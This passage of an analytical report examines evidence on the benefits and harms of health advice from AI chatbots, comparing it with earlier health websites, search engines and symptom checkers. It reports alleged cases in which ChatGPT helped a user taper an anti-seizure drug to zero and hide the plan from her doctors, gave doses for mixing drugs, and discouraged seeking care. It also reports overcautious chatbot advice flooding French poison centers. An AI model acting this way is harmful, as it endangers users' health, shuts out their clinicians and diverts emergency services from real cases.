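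People can act on a chatbot's advice without trusting it. In Gallup's late 2025 survey, Raynes and Maese found that recent users split almost evenly between those who trusted AI health information (33%), distrusted it (34%) or did neither. Only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy.

In the same survey, 11% of recent users believed that AI had recommended something unsafe. If laypeople struggle to tell good answers from bad ones, some users will have missed unsafe advice and others will have thought sound advice was unsafe.

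Chatbot advice may also change how people treat their doctor's advice. In the Sichuan trial, patients with access to the chatbot reported being less satisfied with the visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's instructions. But only 13% of patients answered the questionnaire on this, and hospital records show no material change in whether patients bought their medicines or completed their tests.

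### Skipped and prompted visits

Most people who ask AI about their health also see doctors. Raynes and Maese report that 59% of recent users had used AI for research before a visit and 56% after one. Nearly half (46%) said it had made them more confident in talking to a provider, 22% said it had helped them identify a problem earlier, and 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. In Sichuan, by contrast, patients with the chatbot had more tests, though the Americans judged for themselves which tests were unnecessary.

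A smaller group, 14% of recent users, said that something they learned from AI in the past 30 days had made them skip a healthcare visit they would otherwise have made, according to West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*. The question's wording excludes people who never meant to go.

Gallup converts the 14% into 14 million adults, which may be too high. If a quarter of adults, about 66 million people, use AI for health, 14% of them is roughly 9 million. Reaching 14 million would require about 100 million users. Gallup asked 2,407 people this question, more than two fifths of the sample, so it may have counted recent users more broadly here than in its headline figure of 25%.

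EMARKETER's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care* reports a survey by eHealth, a company that sells health insurance online. In it, 37% of AI health users said the advice had led them not to get care, 30% said it had led them to get care, 27% said it had changed nothing, and 6% said it had changed something about care they were already receiving. The 37% isn't directly comparable with Gallup's 14%, which covers a single month and only visits that people would otherwise have made. Gallup's question about skipped visits also doesn't measure how often chatbot advice leads people to get care.

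National polls don't show Americans generally turning away from doctors. About 85% of American adults get health information from providers at least sometimes, according to an AP report on Pew's October 2025 survey. Mental health may be an exception. Citing KFF's winter poll, the policy group Texas 2036 reports that people who ask AI about their health don't always follow up with a provider, especially when the question is about mental health.

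None of these surveys established whether the skipped visits were necessary. Someone who stays home with a cold on a chatbot's advice saves time and money. The woman with low mood might get a correct warning about her pill, choose a different supplement and never mention her low mood to a doctor. She would avoid the interaction, but any depression would go untreated.

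## Reported harms and how common they may be

One medical case report and four lawsuits against OpenAI describe serious harm to people who had asked ChatGPT about their diet, a medicine or a recreational drug. These accounts help explain how such harm can happen, but they provide almost no evidence of how common it is.

### The bromide case

A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbor was poisoning him. He didn't mention taking any medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. A blood test showed high chloride, but large amounts of bromide can cause a falsely high chloride reading. After consulting poison control, the doctors suspected bromide, and a separate test measured it at 1,700 milligrams per liter, against an upper reference limit of 7.3. He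 spent three weeks in the hospital and was still stable without medication two weeks after he left.

As he improved, he told his doctors how it had happened, and they published his account in August 2025 (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*). He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) is bad for health. He could find advice only on eating less sodium, so he decided to cut out the chloride. After reading in ChatGPT's answers that bromide can replace chloride, he used sodium bromide from the internet in place of salt for three months.

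The poisoning is certain, but only the man's account connects it to ChatGPT. His doctors never saw the conversation. They infer from the dates that he used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and they think the reply was probably about another use of bromide, such as cleaning. He may have asked a general chemistry question and applied the answer to his food, or asked about food and got a dangerous answer. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states that the chatbot suggested the swap, which goes further than the doctors do. The man had also studied nutrition in college and saw the diet as a personal experiment, so his confidence didn't come from ChatGPT alone.

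OpenAI replied by pointing to its terms, which state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*.

Later tests suggest that the answer depended on how the question was worded. Eichenberger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 what can replace chloride, without mentioning food. The answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning. The news site 404 Media later asked ChatGPT the same question and also got sodium bromide as an answer, without a warning, according to Futurism's *Bro Moment*. When another reporter asked how to replace chloride in "my diet", ChatGPT first asked what the goal was, though it also listed bromide (*After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*).

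In October 2026, Illingworth asked four chatbots the man's question for *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, and none repeated the mistake. He found that the problem now is that they leave out information, which was also the main fault in Google's AI Overviews. A check of four chatbots can't rule out an occasional bad reply, but this error is probably much rarer than it was.

### The death of Bowen Wan

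The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had severe epilepsy, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on October 27, 2026. Her case is the best documented of the four lawsuits because the *New York Times* analyzed her chat records.

In November 2025 Amazon told Wan it was cutting her job, and she had until mid-February to find another or leave the United States. She worried that lamotrigine, her anti-seizure medicine, was affecting her speech. In January she asked ChatGPT about lowering her daily dose from 400 to 300 milligrams for job interviews. ChatGPT said this was reasonable and, when she asked, drew up schedules for even lower doses, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊前华人女工程师疑按照ChatGPT指示，自行减少抗癫痫药物后猝死* (2026). Her neurologist told the *Times* that he would not have considered any reduction, given her history.

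She expressed worry about the plan at least 158 times. ChatGPT sometimes suggested that she consult a professional, but often did not. In early February she fell silent for at least two minutes during a phone call with her father, possibly because of a seizure. When she described this to ChatGPT the next day, it told her not to worry too much about her health. In her last days, it told her to stay at zero milligrams even if the day was hard.

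Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed the 25-day schedule for cutting her dose from 400 milligrams to zero and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. They say that on January 29 it advised her not to mention the plan at an appointment, and that it approved when she refused a blood test that could have revealed the plan (凤凰网's *华人女工程师停用癫痫药后死亡 家属起诉OpenAI称ChatGPT指导减药* (2026)). They also argue that ChatGPT's safeguards are weaker in Chinese, the language she used. Researchers could test this by asking it the same questions in Chinese and English.

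Wan died around February 12. According to the family's lawyers, the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and the lamotrigine level in her blood was about a fifth of the lowest level doctors usually aim for. Stopping the medicine probably contributed to her death, because it makes seizures more likely, and frequent seizures raise the risk of such a death. But people who take their medicine as prescribed can also die this way, and she still had several seizures a month on the full dose.

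It is harder to say what she would have done without ChatGPT. She came up with the idea of a lower dose herself, and she had earlier asked ChatGPT about cutting antidepressant pills without telling her doctor. ChatGPT called this a common "self-initiated dosage adjustment", a term that several medical professionals told the *Times* they had never heard (Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*). But she first proposed cutting the dose by only a quarter and reached zero after weeks of conversation, so ChatGPT seems to have done more than agree to a plan she already had.

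OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said it had withdrawn the model involved, GPT-4o, from its consumer apps on February 13. It also said newer models are better at recognizing urgent situations. They may well be, but a test with single questions wouldn't settle it, because Wan exchanged more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT in 2025.

### Three other lawsuits

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died in May 2025. A toxicology report found that a mix of alcohol, the sedative Xanax and kratom, an herbal product with opioid-like effects, had probably stopped his breathing. His parents sued OpenAI a year later. They allege that on the day of the overdose ChatGPT "actively recommended" combining Xanax with kratom and suggested he could add the allergy medicine Benadryl (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026)). Insurance Journal's *California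 Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) reports that the Xanax was meant to treat nausea from the kratom.

One of the family's lawyers said ChatGPT did not offer "even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal". But the family's complaint, as reported by Gizmodo, says ChatGPT did warn that mixing drugs like Xanax with sedatives or opioids could be dangerous. ChatGPT allegedly also told Nelson that Xanax could "smooth out" his high, gave him dosages, and never urged him to get medical help. If so, he did get a relevant warning, but ChatGPT weakened it by giving him dosages.

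According to PPC Land, Nelson began asking ChatGPT about combining drugs in January 2024, and a screenshot from that April shows it refusing to answer. His parents say it stopped refusing with GPT-4o, released in May 2024. He was evidently interested in mixing drugs before ChatGPT would help him, so the dispute is about how much its answers increased the danger. OpenAI replied that he had used an earlier version that is no longer available (Futurism's *Not a Doctor*).

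Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, survived a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, in 2025. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for his earlier symptoms (CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). He says it first told him to see a physician, but in later conversations it dropped that advice, gave him specific drug regimens and encouraged him to ignore friends and family who wanted him to get care. During one dizzy spell, it allegedly told him to take it easy and said he would recover with time, according to eMarketer's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*. If his account is accurate, a test that checked only ChatGPT's first reply would have missed the problem.

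OpenAI told CBS News that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care. It added that blaming chatbots alone for problems with one's own care is misguided and could keep people from useful tools.

The fourth plaintiff, David Rosenthal of Washington State, asked ChatGPT about mental health treatment. He alleges that it helped him choose medications, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. He went into the hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting it, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. Someone whose mental health is getting worse has more reason to consult a chatbot, so the timing alone doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused the crisis.

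All five cases involve ChatGPT, but most people who ask chatbots about health use ChatGPT, so most cases would involve it even if every chatbot were equally safe. None of the five people was asking about hormones or peptides, but this doesn't show that advice on those is safer. Harm from a drug like an anabolic steroid can take years to appear, and by then the user may not connect it with a chatbot's advice.

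### False alarms at French poison centers

Chatbots can also cause harm by being too cautious. Calls to the poison center in Marseille have doubled since July 2026, to an average of 200 a day, according to Antipov's *ChatGPT напугал, Google перестраховался, врачи не справляются. ИИ перегрузил токсикологические центры Франции* (2026). In July and August, calls rose by 78% in Marseille, 51% in Bordeaux, 33% in Lyon and 22% in Toulouse. Staff blame ChatGPT and the arrival of AI Overviews on the French version of Google. Both tools advise people to call at the slightest uncertainty. Callers have asked about a yogurt one day past its date and a salad with a slug in it (Noovo Info's *Manger du moisi, c’est grave?* (2026)).

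Staff at the Paris center say that at least half of callers have already consulted Google or ChatGPT. That is consistent with the Marseille figures, because if AI alone had caused calls to double there, at least half of callers would have used it. But Paris may differ from Marseille, and some of these people would have called anyway. The increase varies so much between cities that something besides AI may also be contributing.

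Some of the harm falls on other people, because a doctor who is answering a needless call can't take one about a real poisoning. In October the centers' association asked the health ministry for another €2 million a year. It has also asked the companies behind the chatbots to improve their advice, but doctors don't want to discourage calls for fear of missing a serious case. Some of the extra calls may have been about real poisonings that would otherwise have gone untreated. Counting those would help show whether the extra caution does any good.

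### Why the cases don't give a rate

If one in every million people who ask ChatGPT about health in a given week came to serious harm because of the answer, that would be 300 people a week, or about 15,600 a year, based on OpenAI's count of 300 million weekly users. If the five known cases were the only ones and had all happened in one year, the rate would be about one in three billion. The first rate is roughly 3,000 times the second, and the published cases are not enough to show which is closer to the truth.

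Cases become public for reasons that have little to do with how common they are. Doctors write up cases that are rare or instructive, journalists prefer a new angle, and lawyers look for a severe injury and a good record of the conversation. Psychiatric Times (2025) complained that AI "stole the stage" in the bromide case, although the hallucinations were arguably more interesting to psychiatrists. Few people heard about other recent patients who got bromide poisoning from supplements, sedatives or too much cough medicine.

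Most smaller harms would never reach a journal or a court. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* gives the hypothetical example of a patient who asks a chatbot about the side effects of a new antidepressant. The chatbot lists common and rare effects together, and the patient gets scared and never takes the first pill. If the depression then gets worse, the doctor may conclude that the drug failed.

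Harm to the woman who takes St. John's wort with her contraceptive pill would be just as hard to count. About 7 in 100 women on the pill become pregnant within a year of ordinary use, mostly because they miss pills. If she became pregnant, neither she nor her doctor might suspect the herb, let alone a chatbot answer that left out its interaction with the pill.

Coincidences create the opposite problem. If 0.3% of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users died each year, about 17,000 would die each week, and many of them would have asked about their illness shortly before. Even if all 300 hypothetical harms were deaths, they would add less than 2% to that number. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) raise a similar difficulty in a case report on psychosis in a chatbot user, where they write that it is unclear how far such cases are new illness and how far they are an existing illness getting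 worse.

No agency systematically collects reports of harm from chatbot advice. The FDA takes reports about medicines and supplements, but these concern the product, not the advice that led someone to take it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog that accepts submissions, includes the bromide case. Voluntary submissions can reveal a new kind of harm, but they can't show how common it is because nobody knows how many cases go unreported.

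### Evidence of benefit

Benefits are at least as hard to count. If a chatbot warns the woman about her pill and she doesn't take the herb, there is nothing to report. People do tell stories about a chatbot that spotted what their doctor had missed, but these are reported as selectively as the harms and need the same checks. Someone would have to confirm the diagnosis, read the conversation and consider whether the doctor would soon have found the problem anyway.

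In Gallup's survey, twice as many recent users said AI had helped them identify a problem earlier as said it had recommended something unsafe. This doesn't establish that AI helps twice as many people as it endangers, because someone who used AI to find a problem can't know when they would have found it without AI.

There is some evidence that chatbot answers can be safer than those people get elsewhere. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, physicians compared replies from an older version of ChatGPT with replies experienced doctors had written on a web forum, and rated ChatGPT's as more correct and less often potentially harmful. But the study did not follow patients to see whether they got better.

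Even a mediocre chatbot answer might help people who turn to AI because they can't afford or reach a doctor, and who would otherwise guess. This is the strongest argument for benefit, but these people can usually search the web too. In the Oxford trial, people who used their normal sources chose the right action about as often as those who used a chatbot, though newer models might do better.

### What a fair comparison would need

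A fair assessment would compare chatbots with what the same people would otherwise have done. The woman might have asked a pharmacist, read the leaflet in the pill packet, relied on a shop's website or taken the herb without checking. A chatbot that gives a good warning nine times out of ten is worse than the pharmacist and probably much better than the shop's website.

The clearest way to measure the effects of chatbot advice is to randomly offer some people a chatbot and let others use their usual sources, as the Oxford and Sichuan teams did, and then record what happens to their health. The outcomes should include wrong doses, medicines stopped without advice, delayed care, unnecessary visits and problems caught early. Such a trial could measure common effects within months.

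Measuring very rare harms would require a very large study. To be 95% confident that serious harm affects fewer than one user in a million each week, researchers would have to observe about three million person-weeks without a single case, which means following nearly 58,000 people for a year. Comparing chatbot users with non-users would require far more people, because some non-users also stop taking their medicines when they shouldn't.

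To study rare harms, hospitals could ask patients who had a dangerous seizure after changing their medicine whether they had consulted a chatbot, and ask the same of similar patients who had no such seizure. If chatbot use were much more common in the first group, that would be a reason for concern, although people who already want to stop their medicine may also be more likely to ask a chatbot. Poison centers could start sooner by asking every caller what prompted the call and recording whether the danger was real.

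Any such study should also report results separately for people who rely heavily on a chatbot. An average over hundreds of millions of users, most of whom ask a question or two, would be a poor estimate of the risk to someone like Bowen Wan.

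## Comparison with earlier health information on the internet

Researchers had the same trouble counting harm from health websites 25 years ago, when worry was also widespread and documented cases were few. Search engines later raised new fears, as did symptom checkers, programs that ask about symptoms and suggest a diagnosis or how urgently to get care. Symptom checkers are the most similar to chatbots because they also question the user and give a single answer.

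### Health websites and forums

In 1998, the medical journal article *Cancer information and the Internet* warned that the internet could "cause tremendous harm through erroneous, misleading, and deceptive information". Researchers led by Impicciatore had checked 41 websites on fever in children a year earlier and found that only four gave full and accurate information, according to *Differences in Perceptions of Health Information*. In 2002, a BMJ editorial, *The quality of health information on the internet*, counted at least 80 studies with similar findings.

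In 2002, Gunther Eysenbach and colleagues reviewed studies of the quality of health information on the web. Of these studies, 70% concluded that the quality was low, according to White and Horvitz's summary in *Cyberchondria* (2008). The figure is a share of studies, not of websites, and the studies' most common criteria included a site's design as well as its accuracy and completeness. White and Horvitz also describe a 2001 study by Berland and colleagues, who found that the information was generally valid but likely to be incomplete. Much the same is true of Google's AI Overviews.

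Website owners responded to Berland's study much as AI companies now respond to critical studies. According to PBS's *Health on the Web*, they said their sites had improved since the researchers collected their data the previous fall. Berland agreed that the internet was "a moving target".

There was much less evidence that bad pages hurt anyone. For *Analysis of Cases of Harm Associated With Use of Health Information*, Crocco, Villasis-Keever and Jadad (2002) searched five databases of medical and psychological research up to early 2001. They found 1,512 abstracts and read 186 papers in full, three of which described harm. One reported emotional harm to two people after poor searches, and another reported dogs poisoned because of misinformation. The third reported liver and kidney failure in a cancer patient who had found wrong information about a medicine online. Crocco and colleagues wrote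 that the risk might be low, but that underreporting or bias could also explain the small number of cases.

Most of the remedies tried to help readers recognize a good site. Gagliardi and Jadad counted 47 instruments for rating health sites in 1997 and another 51 four years later, so readers also had to decide which rating to trust. The best-known quality mark was HONcode, from the Health On the Net Foundation in Geneva. Certified sites had to say, for example, whether medically trained people had written their advice. Checking every page would have been nearly impossible, so the foundation assessed publishers and their practices, and a certified site could still give a wrong dose.

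The foundation closed HONcode on December 15, 2022, saying on its website only that it could no longer maintain the service (quoted in Cherian, 2023, *Health On the Net Foundation 'permanently discontinued'*). It had announced the closure in September, and ChatGPT came out only two weeks before the service closed, so the chatbot wasn't the cause. The moderator of the forum where Cherian posted the notice, a longtime HONcode supporter, thought that probably only a tiny minority of readers had ever heard of it. The Australasian Menopause Society, which held the certificate for 17 years, says in *HON Affiliation* that it still follows the principles, but the foundation no longer checks that it does.

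The World Health Organization also tried to create a web domain reserved for trusted health information and failed twice, according to Ana (2023), in *Health On the Net Foundation 'permanently discontinued' (8) The role of WHO*. Ana repeats another member's explanation that commercial interests won. Eysenbach advised readers to consult several sites because a single site rarely gives complete information, Digital Health reported.

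### Search engines

The main fear about search engines was that people would look up a headache and end up reading about brain tumors. White and Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft, used the word cyberchondria for concern about common symptoms that grows without good reason after people read about them online.

They first examined what search engines showed. For each symptom, they counted how often pages mentioned it together with each of three possible causes, two usually harmless and one serious. They did this for a random sample of 40 million web pages, for the results of Microsoft's general search engine, and for the results of its specialized health site. The serious cause made up these shares of the mentions:

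| Symptom and serious cause | Random web pages | General search | Health site search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache, brain tumor | 3% | 26% | 0% |
| Muscle twitches, ALS (a fatal nerve disease) | 7% | 50% | 0% |
| Chest pain, heart attack | 15% | 37% | 10% |

Only about one person in 10,000 develops a brain tumor in a given year, so a reader who took the share of mentions as a probability would greatly overestimate the risk.

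White and Horvitz then studied 11 months of browsing records from people who had agreed to share them. Of the 8,732 people who searched for one of 12 common symptoms, about 5% went on to search for a serious illness or add a word such as "fatal", according to Digital Health's *Better search*. In a survey of 515 Microsoft employees, nearly nine in ten said that a search about basic symptoms had at some point led them to read about serious illnesses, and one in five said this happened often or always. The results are compatible because people can read about a brain tumor without searching for one, and the survey covered searches from any time in the past. Neither result shows that searching made people anxious, and White and Horvitz acknowledge that some may just have been curious.

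Later studies that measured anxiety found no increase. For *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, Levine and Mehrotra (2021) gave 5,000 American adults a short medical case in April 2019 and asked them to imagine it was happening to a close relative. The participants named up to three likely diagnoses and chose how urgently to get care, then searched the internet for an average of 12 minutes and answered again.

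| | Before searching | After searching |
|---|---|---|
| Included the right diagnosis | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| Chose the right urgency (within a day, or later) | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| Anxiety, from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Diagnoses became slightly more accurate because 9.6% of participants switched to a correct answer, while 5.4% switched away from one. The other 85% kept their original diagnosis. The study had no control group, so some participants may have improved just by thinking about the case a second time.

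In *A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching* (2019), Martin, Quaye and colleagues randomly assigned 300 patients in two Baltimore emergency departments to search Google while they waited or not to search. The trial ran from March to August 2017. The patients then listed their three most likely diagnoses. At least two matched the clinician's list for 27.6% of those who searched and 23.8% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Searching didn't raise anxiety, but the researchers measured anxiety after the patients had seen a clinician, who may have calmed them. Nearly half of the patients had searched before they arrived, which would make any effect harder to detect.

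The same trial tested one of the main remedies, the knowledge cards that Google had begun to show. These boxes contained medical information that physicians had reviewed, and they listed the more probable conditions first. Half of the patients who searched had the cards turned on and half had them turned off, and the two groups did about equally well (27.0% and 28.3%). This may not have been a fair test, because at the time the cards appeared only if someone typed an exact term such as "chest pain", and not for "my chest has been hurting for 2 weeks". Several of the researchers worked for Google, which had an interest in a favourable result.

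Another worry was that search results would mislead people about treatments. Wei Zexi, a 21-year-old Chinese student with a rare cancer, found a hospital through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. His family reportedly paid it 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for an experimental treatment that didn't help, and he died in April 2016. After a public outcry, China required search engines to label advertisements clearly.

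*The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* (Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 60 people, mostly university students, judged whether each of ten treatments works. They answered unaided for some treatments, and for others they saw a page of ten search results that the researchers had assembled. Participants were right 43% of the time unaided, 65% when eight of the ten results were correct, and 23% when eight were wrong.

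Other efforts tried to improve search itself or to discourage it. *Setting the Public Agenda for Online Health Search* (Greenberg, D'Andrea and Lorence, 2004) described a plan that an accreditation body and a consumer group had drawn up with search experts and patients. Some governments ran "Don't Google It" campaigns. These campaigns probably prevented little harm, because searching did little to change people's answers in the later studies.

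### Symptom checkers

Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, tested 23 free symptom checkers with 45 written cases. The checkers listed the right diagnosis first in 34% of the evaluations. They gave the right advice about urgency in 57%, ranging from 33% for the worst checker to 78% for the best. This advice was right more often for emergencies (80%) than for cases that people could treat at home (33%), so the checkers more often sent people to a doctor unnecessarily than missed an emergency.

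Those results were roughly as good as the telephone advice lines many clinics use, and better than a general internet search, according to Medical Xpress' *How accurate are symptom checkers?* (2015). A patient deciding at night whether to go to the hospital may have only a phone line or Google as an alternative.

Symptom checkers did not improve on average over the next five years. In *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022) tested 22 checkers on the same 45 cases in 2020. The median accuracy in judging urgency was 55.8%, compared with 59.1% in 2015. The checkers were also less cautious and missed over 40% of emergencies, about twice the earlier rate. The two tests covered partly different products, and five of the eight checkers included in both had improved.

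Health services adopted them anyway. Britain's National Health Service launched an online version of its 111 advice line in 2017, and an evaluation found no sign that it reduced the use of health care. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, who cite this evaluation, reviewed 19 studies of advice on urgency:

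| Who or what gave the answer | Range of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual symptom checkers | 11.5% to 90.0% |
| Language models, mainly GPT-3 and GPT-4 | 57.8% to 76.0% |
| Laypeople on their own | 47.3% to 62.4% |

Which symptom checker people use therefore matters more than whether they use one. Most of the studies used clear-cut invented cases, which are easier than real ones, but some checkers also do well with hard cases. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* reports 91% accuracy for one checker on real cases that a health service had triaged wrongly.

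A good symptom checker can also improve people's decisions about how urgently to get care, which a chatbot did not do in the only trial that compared the two directly. For *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) recruited 600 people in Germany in March 2024. Each person read a real patient's written description, chose how urgently to get care, saw advice from either ChatGPT or the symptom checker Ada, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's advice but barely changed with ChatGPT's (54.8% before and 54.2% after).

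The participants read prepared answers from ChatGPT and couldn't ask it their own questions. The researchers had also picked Ada because it was among the best symptom checkers. Current chatbots give better advice on how urgently to seek care than those of early 2024. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that a more fluent tool necessarily leads to better decisions.

### Chatbots compared with the older sources

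The older sources differ from one another as much as they differ from chatbots:

| | Websites and forums | Search engines | Symptom checkers | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources the user sees | One page, or several forum replies | Usually about ten results | One result | One reply, sometimes with links |
| Visible author | Often named on websites, often a pseudonym on forums | Only on the pages themselves | The company | The company; authors of source pages only through links |
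| Tailored to the person | Only on forums | Only through the search terms | Yes, from set questions | Yes, from anything the user types or connects |
| Follow-up questions | Only from forum members | Few or none | Yes, as a matter of course | Sometimes |
| Correction of a mistake | The publisher edits the page, or other members object | The company can lower a page's rank | The developer changes the program | The company can change the model, but there is no page to fix |
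| Checks by outsiders | Anyone can read a public page | Anyone can repeat the search | Testers can re-enter the same case | Testers can repeat a question, but not see private conversations |

Tailoring and follow-up questions are therefore not new, but chatbots handle a wider range of requests. Ada wouldn't help someone plan a course of supplements, while a chatbot will discuss symptoms, suggest an herb, give a dose and answer objections. Symptom checkers also ask their questions before giving advice, so users can't skip them as easily as a question at the end of a long chatbot reply.

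A chatbot can combine a pharmacist's page with a seller's page in a single reply without showing who wrote what, so quality marks on websites lose much of their purpose.

Persuasiveness is harder to compare, because no study appears to have shown people the same health claim in a chatbot's reply and in a list of search results. Pogacar's experiment showed that search results can be very persuasive. There is some reason to expect chatbots to be more persuasive. Kopka and colleagues interviewed 24 people and found that users trusted advice more when it seemed personal or when getting it felt like a social interaction. But participants in their trial made no better decisions after reading ChatGPT's advice, and people who trust a tool don't always follow it.

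The biggest change for outsiders is that it is harder to check what someone was told. The advertisement Wei saw was on a public page, and his complaint about it led to new rules within months. Bowen Wan's exchanges with ChatGPT were private and became known only after her death. The model she used is no longer in OpenAI's consumer apps, so testers can't put her questions to it there. Schmieding and colleagues, by contrast, could retest several of the 2015 symptom checkers with the original cases. Search companies also knew far more than outsiders did. White and Horvitz could study thousands of searchers because Microsoft had their browsing records.

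### Was the earlier alarm overdone?

People could conclude from this history that new health technology always causes alarm, and that the alarm about chatbots will fade too. The best support for this view is that searching didn't make people more anxious in either of the later studies, or make Levine and Mehrotra's participants more likely to rush to a hospital. Even before they searched, those participants recognized 87% of emergencies as needing care within a day.

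The evidence on serious harm is weaker. Three articles in a database search can't establish that websites were safe, just as a few lawsuits can't establish that chatbots are dangerous. The alarm about the quality of online information was justified, because most evaluations found it poor and wrong search results changed people's answers about treatments.

Perhaps search was harmless by 2019 partly because the alarm had led companies to fix it. Levine and Mehrotra suggest this, noting that search engines had begun to show information from major medical centers. Martin's trial gives the idea little support, because patients did no better with Google's vetted health features than without them. But the trial wasn't designed to test whether those features kept people away from dangerous pages.

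None of these studies followed people who were changing a dose over several weeks. They mostly cover one-time questions about symptoms, so their results are reassuring for someone who asks a chatbot about a headache but provide almost no evidence about using one to plan a hormone regimen.

### Did comparing sources protect people?

The opposite view is that chatbots are more dangerous than search because they give one personal answer, and people no longer see sources that disagree. Wei's story fits this view. He learned that his treatment had no scientific support only after his family had paid for it, when a friend outside China looked it up on Google. In Kopka's interviews, contradictory recommendations made people more likely to see a doctor, which suggests that disagreement can warn people. People in Yun and Bickmore's small survey also checked chatbot advice less often than other online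 advice, though they followed it less often too.

However, comparing search results seems to have protected people less than this view assumes. In Pogacar's experiment, when eight of the ten results were wrong, the other two were always correct, but participants still did much worse than with no results. Real search pages could be just as one-sided, in which case someone comparing them would mostly have found agreement. Pogacar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 81% of the top ten results for questions about treatments said that the treatment helped, and only 7% said that it didn't.

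White and Horvitz cite a survey in which 75% of people who looked up health information online did not check its source or date. In the Oxford trial, people who used their usual sources were better than chatbot users at naming a relevant condition, but no better at choosing what to do.

For a single question, most people probably lose little by not seeing a list of search results. The loss is likely to matter more when the results would have openly disagreed, as they might about a risky supplement, and when someone returns to the same chatbot day after day. ChatGPT reassured Wan, who kept expressing doubts, in a way that a web search doesn't.

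## Warnings, refusals, curated sources and law

A company can make its chatbot warn users, refuse some questions or answer from a database that specialists maintain, and a government can restrict what the company offers. These safeguards address different problems. One way to judge each is by whether the woman on the contraceptive pill would learn from it that St. John's wort can make the pill less effective.

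### How often chatbots warn

Researchers use the word "disclaimer" both for statements about the chatbot, such as "I am not a doctor", and for advice to the user, such as "ask your pharmacist". Studies that count only the first kind find few disclaimers in many recent models, while studies that count the second find them in nearly every answer.

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give advice. Between February and April 2025, they asked models released from 2022 onward 500 common patient questions, three times each. Such statements appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

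The 2022 baseline is weak because it comes from only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model's average also depended heavily on mental health questions, where it gave a disclaimer 80.7% of the time. It did so only 0.3% of the time on questions about medication safety and interactions, so the rate for those questions could hardly fall further. The paper reports a similar fall for medical images, to 1.05% in 2025, but this doesn't fit its own figures. Gemini 2.0 Flash alone gave disclaimers on 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type, which would put the average for that year's four models at about 10%.

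Newer models don't all follow the trend. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, gave 41 models 19 invented mental health cases, each written as if by a clinician, a relative or the patient. The models wrote 35,055 answers. Overall, 11% said that the model wasn't a doctor or wasn't qualified to advise, rising to 21% when the question was about medication. The rates for some current models, when the patient was asking, were very different:

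| Model | Says it is not a doctor or not qualified | Advises seeing a professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 99% |
| Grok 4.6 | 40% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 91% | 99% |

Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern across model generations. Google's models mostly dropped the statement, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had included in 62% of its answers to patients. xAI's models may have added it, since Grok 3 never used it in the 2025 test. Both teams tested the models through the developers' programming interfaces, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

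Advice to see a professional is far more common. For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues sent 227 real patient questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the person should consult a professional, and all four models gave more urgent advice for more urgent cases. Grok 3 told people to see a professional, without conditions, in 89% of its answers.

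If a chatbot suggests asking a pharmacist in nearly every answer, users can't tell from that advice whether their question needs a pharmacist more than most do. The statement that a chatbot isn't a doctor has the same weakness. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, which used ten invented eye emergencies, DeepSeek R1's disclaimers had almost no relationship to how often its answers were potentially harmful.

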